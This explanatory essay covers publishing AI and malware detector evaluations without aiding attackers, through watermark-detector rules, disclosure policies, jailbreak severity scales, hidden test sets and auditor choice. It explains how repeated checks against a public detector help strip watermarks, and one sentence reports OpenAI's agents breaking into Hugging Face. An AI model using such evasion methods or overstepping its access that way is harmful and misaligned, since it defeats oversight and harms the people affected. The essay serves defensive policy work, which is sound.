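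A 2019 EU regulation on platforms and the businesses that sell through them deals more directly with gaming. A platform must disclose the main parameters it uses to rank sellers, and why some matter more than others. It need not disclose its algorithms. It may also withhold information that would "with reasonable certainty" let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results, but a vague worry about gaming does not meet that standard. The regulation began to apply in July 2020, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of it because newer laws overlap with it.

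Under rules for the most capable AI models, regulators receive more information than the public. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may omit from it anything that would undermine the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

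California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer alone decides what to redact at the time of publication, though an investigator can later check whether a redaction was justified.

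Neither the code nor SB 53 expressly requires developers to publish how often their classifiers stop harmless requests, or to tell users when a safeguard has weakened an answer. Both mainly address severe harm from powerful models. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 therefore probably complied with both, and customers and researchers got it changed.

### Detectors that the public must be able to use

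Some laws go further and require AI companies to help the public detect their systems' output. California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden, durable mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made a given piece of content. The tool must accept uploads and links and let other software call it. An amendment delayed the law's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

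The California law doesn't cover text, but the EU's AI Act does. Article 50 requires providers to mark machine-generated content so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. The first draft of a code of practice on marking such content, from December 2025, called for providers to offer a free public detector that reports a confidence level with its results.

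Such a tool could rarely clear an accused student. It detects only its own maker's watermark, so a text that tests negative could still have come from another company's model or lost its watermark when someone reworded it.

A public detector lets attackers check whether they have removed a watermark. The more durable the watermark, the more this helps them. If each altered version has an 85 percent chance of losing the mark, an attacker without the detector succeeds 85 percent of the time, and one with it needs 1.2 attempts on average. If the chance is only 5 percent and the attempts are independent, an attacker without the detector will usually fail, but one with it will succeed after about 20 attempts on average.

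Attackers can practice more efficiently when they see confidence scores, as they could with exact scores against the toy detector. The draft EU code would therefore help attackers less if providers reported confidence in a few broad bands.

California lets companies set reasonable limits on access to the detection tool to deal with demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their AI systems. A daily limit on checks might qualify, though it's unclear whether removing a watermark from a finished image counts as a risk to the system that made it.

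Makers can avoid part of the problem with digital signatures. A company attaches a record of origin to a file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, and repeated checks don't help them forge one. But anyone can remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot, so companies need a watermark for files that have lost the record. They must still decide how many watermark checks to allow each user. A journalist verifying one photograph needs only a few, while an attacker trying to remove a durable mark may need hundreds.

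## How can an evaluation be published without helping attackers?

A company that publishes test results for its detector, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it, has to decide what to leave out. Some parts of an evaluation let readers check the company's claims but hardly help an attacker. Others mainly help attackers, and a few are useful to both readers and attackers.

| Part of the evaluation | Does it let outsiders check the claim? | Does it let an attacker act? |
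|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | Slightly, by showing what nobody tested |
| Testers' access | Yes | Hardly |
| Effort | Yes | Slightly, by showing what an attack costs |
| Finds per unit of effort | Yes | Slightly, for the same reason |
| False positive rate | Yes | Slightly, by narrowing the range of likely thresholds |
| General type of weakness | Partly | Yes, if it is specific |
| Working attack inputs | Yes, more directly than anything else | Yes, at least until a repair |
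| Exact thresholds | Only if they have the detector | Yes, if they have a copy of the model |
| Private test set | Yes | Yes, if it contains attacks |

Almost any public report can include the test result, who the testers were, what they knew, how long they spent and how many harmless inputs the detector flagged. Readers need the last four to judge a claim that nobody got past the detector. An attacker learns mainly how much effort an attack takes. If testers needed 30 hours, a spammer who hopes to earn $100 may pick another target, while a well-funded group learns that it can afford the attack.

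Disclosing a type of weakness helps attackers more when the description is specific. People trying to get past an AI-text detector usually try rewording first, so its maker gives away little by admitting that rewording works. But when Skylight revealed that Cylance's malware model relied too heavily on certain text strings, it saved attackers most of the research. Before publishing a description of a weakness, a maker can estimate how many hours it would save a competent attacker.

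Working attack inputs are the best evidence of a weakness and the most dangerous thing to publish, because anyone with the product can try them. An exact threshold adds little for a customer who already knows the detection and false positive rates, but an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to tell when they have changed a file enough to avoid detection.

### Different reports for different readers

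A maker can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sets out three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. It would publish the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. It would share detailed methods and complete threat models only with trusted researchers, companies and government agencies. It would share specific vulnerabilities only with those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer, until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

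The forum restricts complete threat models because a detailed account of how someone might cause an epidemic is dangerous, but a malware threat model is rarely dangerous, for example "the attacker can buy the scanner and test files on it".

The forum also lets the results influence what a company publishes. For example, a report would normally name the model, but might not if the model turned out to be unusually dangerous. This is sensible in a single case, but if companies publish good results in full and bad ones only in outline, the public record will make models look safer than they are. A company can avoid this by deciding before the test which numbers it will publish, and letting the results affect only how much it reveals about methods of attack.

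*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers, but treats openness as the default. If a set of questions is too dangerous to release, the guide recommends that evaluators explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. It also recommends that they send jailbreak methods to developers or government institutes and give the public only a general description.

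### What outside testers need

Under any of these arrangements, the public relies on the people who saw the full evaluation. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for their work. The forum's founders include the testing organisations METR, SecureBio and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

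As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, AEF-1 requires that testers can at least send queries of their own choosing, and ideally examine the model's internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. The requirement that testers choose their own queries rules out having the maker run a fixed list of inputs for them, because they can't carry out an adaptive attack without changing each query based on the last answer.

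Adan and colleagues also show why a list of participants is weak evidence of independence. In a 2025 exercise run by several governments' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing, translated material and co-authored the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that the Kenyan institute ran any of the models. A useful public summary therefore states who ran the detector and who could have repeated the test, as well as who took part.

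### Notice first, publication later

AEF-1 also requires testers to have a public policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon give malicious people meaningful help, and has a specific, feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and, if the system is already public, publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

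For behavioural flaws, which include deception, manipulation and most weaknesses in safeguards, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is likely and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products without giving attackers much help. By that reasoning, testers who find that an essay detector wrongly flags non-native English speakers should publish quickly, because universities could stop relying on the detector and cheats would gain almost nothing.

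Private notice to the developer works best when combined with a deadline for publication. Suppose a developer needs 30 days to repair a detector, and attackers who haven't heard of the weakness have a 1 percent chance of discovering it on any given day. If testers publish at once, attackers can use the weakness for 30 days. If testers tell only the developer, attackers can use it for about four days on average, because they probably won't find it before the repair. But if the developer has no deadline and takes 300 days, the average rises to more than 200 days, far longer than the 30 days under immediate publication.

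This scheme doesn't suit learned detectors well because some of their weaknesses have no good fix. Transluce counts a weakness as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible, so the 60-day rule doesn't cover unfixable weaknesses. Transluce may also withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the system.

Transluce may hold back some of its attack inputs even from the developer. A developer who receives all 100 successful inputs can train the detector to recognise those 100 and report a complete repair. If Transluce keeps 50 of them, it can check whether the new version also stops attacks the developer has never seen.

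### Selling early access

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, pays researchers for new attacks on AI systems and turns them into probes, which are packaged tests that anyone with the right software can run. In *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the team announced that it was releasing its scanner, 179 community probes and six probes from its bounty programme. Companies that pay for the managed version also get nearly 500 probes that 0DIN has not yet made public.

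0DIN's paying customers can test their own systems before an attack becomes widely known. Mozilla argues that keeping its tools closed would make 0DIN slightly stronger but leave the rest of the internet weaker. Yet for every bounty probe in the first release, these customers had access to about 80 unpublished ones.

The arrangement pays for research that might not otherwise happen, but it also gives 0DIN a reason to delay publication, since early access is worth more when the public has to wait longer. Small organisations that can't pay stay exposed until the probes are published. A probe is a working attack input, so selling hundreds of them is safe only if the seller checks its buyers carefully and no buyer leaks the collection. A fixed release date for each probe would limit the delay and the exposure of small organisations, but not the risk from selling the probes.

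### Rating a jailbreak without describing it

After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale would let a company tell the public how severe a jailbreak is without explaining how it works.

In the draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

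- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack
- how easily an attacker can learn the method

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Otherwise the scores together set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner can detect it.

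The Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 would also rate zero if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and the draft doesn't specify who decides the first score when a company and a government disagree about it.

The fourth score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential, which can lower the jailbreak's final level. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a reader who sees only the final level can't tell a weak attack from a strong one that few people know about, so companies should publish all four scores.

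Anthropic also published a list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers are supposed to block. The classifiers should stop all requests to develop malware, for example, but allow ordinary debugging and the repair of known flaws. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers should test against clear specifications like this one. Outsiders can use the list to check whether a supposed bypass got anything the classifiers were meant to stop. Attackers can use it to learn which requests should get through, but those are the ones Anthropic considers least dangerous.

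### Public and hidden test sets

The maker of a detector can misuse a public test set even if no attacker does. Suppose a malware detector catches 80 percent of new malware, and its maker adds a public test's 1,000 files to the training data. The detector may now catch 990 of those files, so its score rises from 80 to 99 percent, but customers are hardly any safer. Developers can also train on test data by accident, because they train language models on much of the public internet. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of the ten recent ones.

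Evaluators can detect whether a developer has trained on a test by publishing only part of it and keeping the rest hidden. ISED recommends comparing scores on the two parts. If a detector catches 99 percent of the public files and 80 percent of equally difficult hidden ones, its maker has probably trained on the public part. But developers can use published test items to generate similar ones for training, so according to ISED, evaluators have to keep a large share hidden.

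AILuminate, a safety test for language models run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the consortium splits its prompts between a public practice test and a hidden official test, and keeps others in reserve as replacements. MLCommons (2026) still expects the test to lose value over time, partly because a company has to see prompts to run its model on them. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, companies can also prepare with an online practice test that uses about half the full set, so a company that kept its logs could collect many of the prompts.

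Hiding a test set also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 100 of the 100,000 supposedly harmless files in a test, but 50 of those 100 are really malware that the evaluator mislabelled. The published false positive rate would be 0.1 percent, when the true rate is about 0.05 percent. The detector's maker can't show that the test is wrong without seeing the files. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, add that private evaluators may have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and that their tests can be biased even when they act in good faith.

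Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content secret but publishing its design, meaning what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American university entrance exam, works this way. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Publishing a test's design lets outsiders criticise its purpose and methods, but they still can't check the secret content for errors such as a mislabelled file.

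An evaluator can let others check a hidden test set later by publishing a cryptographic hash of it before the test. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single file. When the set is no longer useful, the evaluator releases it, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash and look for errors.

### A test that neither side can read

If an evaluator has to send hidden test questions to the model maker's servers, the maker can see them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Double Blind Evals* by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused AILuminate prompts inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

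The enclave first produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which Google and the evaluator both check. Google then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Each side can hide parts of its code from the other, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. The enclave runs the test once both sides have approved the code.

The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using approved operations, so the evaluator could not inspect or restrict all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence that the enclave was running the right software. Trask and colleagues report that computing costs were low and that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. An antivirus company could use the same method to let outsiders test its model on secret files.

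However, the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini was. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that graded the answers, gave Google a confidential report and published no score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The enclave protected the company's and the evaluator's secrets, but they still had to decide what to tell the public.

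### The Workado case

A maker can also publish an impressive figure without good evidence. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of misleading customers about its AI-text detector. Workado advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate, but independent testing found it was right only 53 percent of the time on general-purpose text.

In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Workado had not built or trained the model and had never tested it on the kind of text its customers usually submitted. The company had relied on results the model's developers published online. The developers had trained the model on abstracts of academic papers, although Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's *Decision and Order* notes that Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

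Customers would have learned little even from an honest accuracy figure. Suppose half of the texts in a test are machine-written. A detector that flags 95 percent of those and 89 percent of the human-written ones is 53 percent accurate. A detector that flags 10 percent of the machine-written texts and 4 percent of the human-written ones is also 53 percent accurate, but it would miss most cheats, while the first would accuse most honest writers. A buyer needs both error rates and a description of the texts in the test.

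The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, but it doesn't have to publish it. EPIC, a privacy group, had urged the FTC to make Workado submit its claims to an independent auditor. Under the order, customers still depend on the FTC to check Workado's claims.

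### Trusting a tester the maker chose

One objection to all of these arrangements is that readers must trust a chosen tester's summary. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, for example, Anthropic replied that government institutes, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody outside that group could check how well the testers had worked or what they had agreed not to mention.

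A maker can also choose among testers after seeing their results. Suppose a detector is weak enough that any competent team has a 50 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If the maker hires five teams, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one finds none. The maker can then publish only that team's report, which may be entirely accurate.

One response is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for testing Gemini and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pool the money for audits, or that companies could pay their auditors but not select them. An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 2028. The law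 would make audits more common, but requiring a company to hire an auditor does not by itself stop it from hiring a lenient one.

Evaluators can also publish the terms of their evaluation. In August 2026 METR released its review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. Because that exclusion is public, readers know not to treat the review as explaining the behaviour's origins in training. Transluce similarly warns that confidentiality agreements may prevent it from following its usual disclosure policy.

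These measures don't remove the need for trust, but they make a dishonest summary easier to detect. If the maker announces each test before it starts, people will notice a missing report. If a second team that the maker didn't choose gets very different results, readers will know to doubt one of them. Testers who must release their files after a year have to expect others to repeat their work.

### A public report on a malware detector

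Suppose a company sells a malware scanner whose model runs on customers' computers. After a round of testing and a repair, it could publish this:

> Two outside teams attacked version 4.2 of the scanner. They assumed a criminal who wants to run malware on a customer's Windows computer and can buy the scanner and test files on it without limit. Nobody tested malicious documents or tampering with the training data. The company chose the first team and gave it an ordinary customer's copy. An industry association chose the second team, which also received the feature list, the parameters and the threshold. The company announced both tests in advance and paid fixed fees. It could delay publication by up to 60 days but could not change the findings. Each team spent 400 hours altering the same 500 malicious programs, all of which the scanner had caught, and checked that the altered versions still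 worked. The first team found two methods, one of them after 35 hours, and got 60 programs past the scanner (12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 15 percent). The second found five methods, the first after 6 hours, and got 210 past it (42 percent, with an interval of 38 to 46 percent). Most successful attacks added material that did not affect what the program did. On unaltered files newer than its training data, version 4.2 caught 94 percent of 20,000 malicious programs and flagged 480 of a million harmless ones. The company received 135 of the 270 evasive programs and retrained the scanner. The new version, 4.3, catches 131 of those 135 and 96 of the 135 that the teams held back, and it flags 550 of the million harmless programs. Neither team has designed new attacks against it. The teams are withholding the altered programs, the exact threshold and the test files. They have published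 a hash of the test set and will let any qualified laboratory examine the files in 12 months.

A customer can see that attackers with full knowledge may do much better than those with only the product, although the team with full knowledge may simply have been more skilled. The repair works on 97 percent of the attacks the company saw but only 71 percent of those it didn't, so the company can't honestly claim to have fixed the weakness. A criminal learns that adding material to a malicious file can help it get past the scanner, which most malware authors would try anyway, but gets no file to copy and no threshold to aim for. The company can advertise the 94 percent detection rate if it makes clear that the figure applies to malware nobody had altered to evade the scanner.
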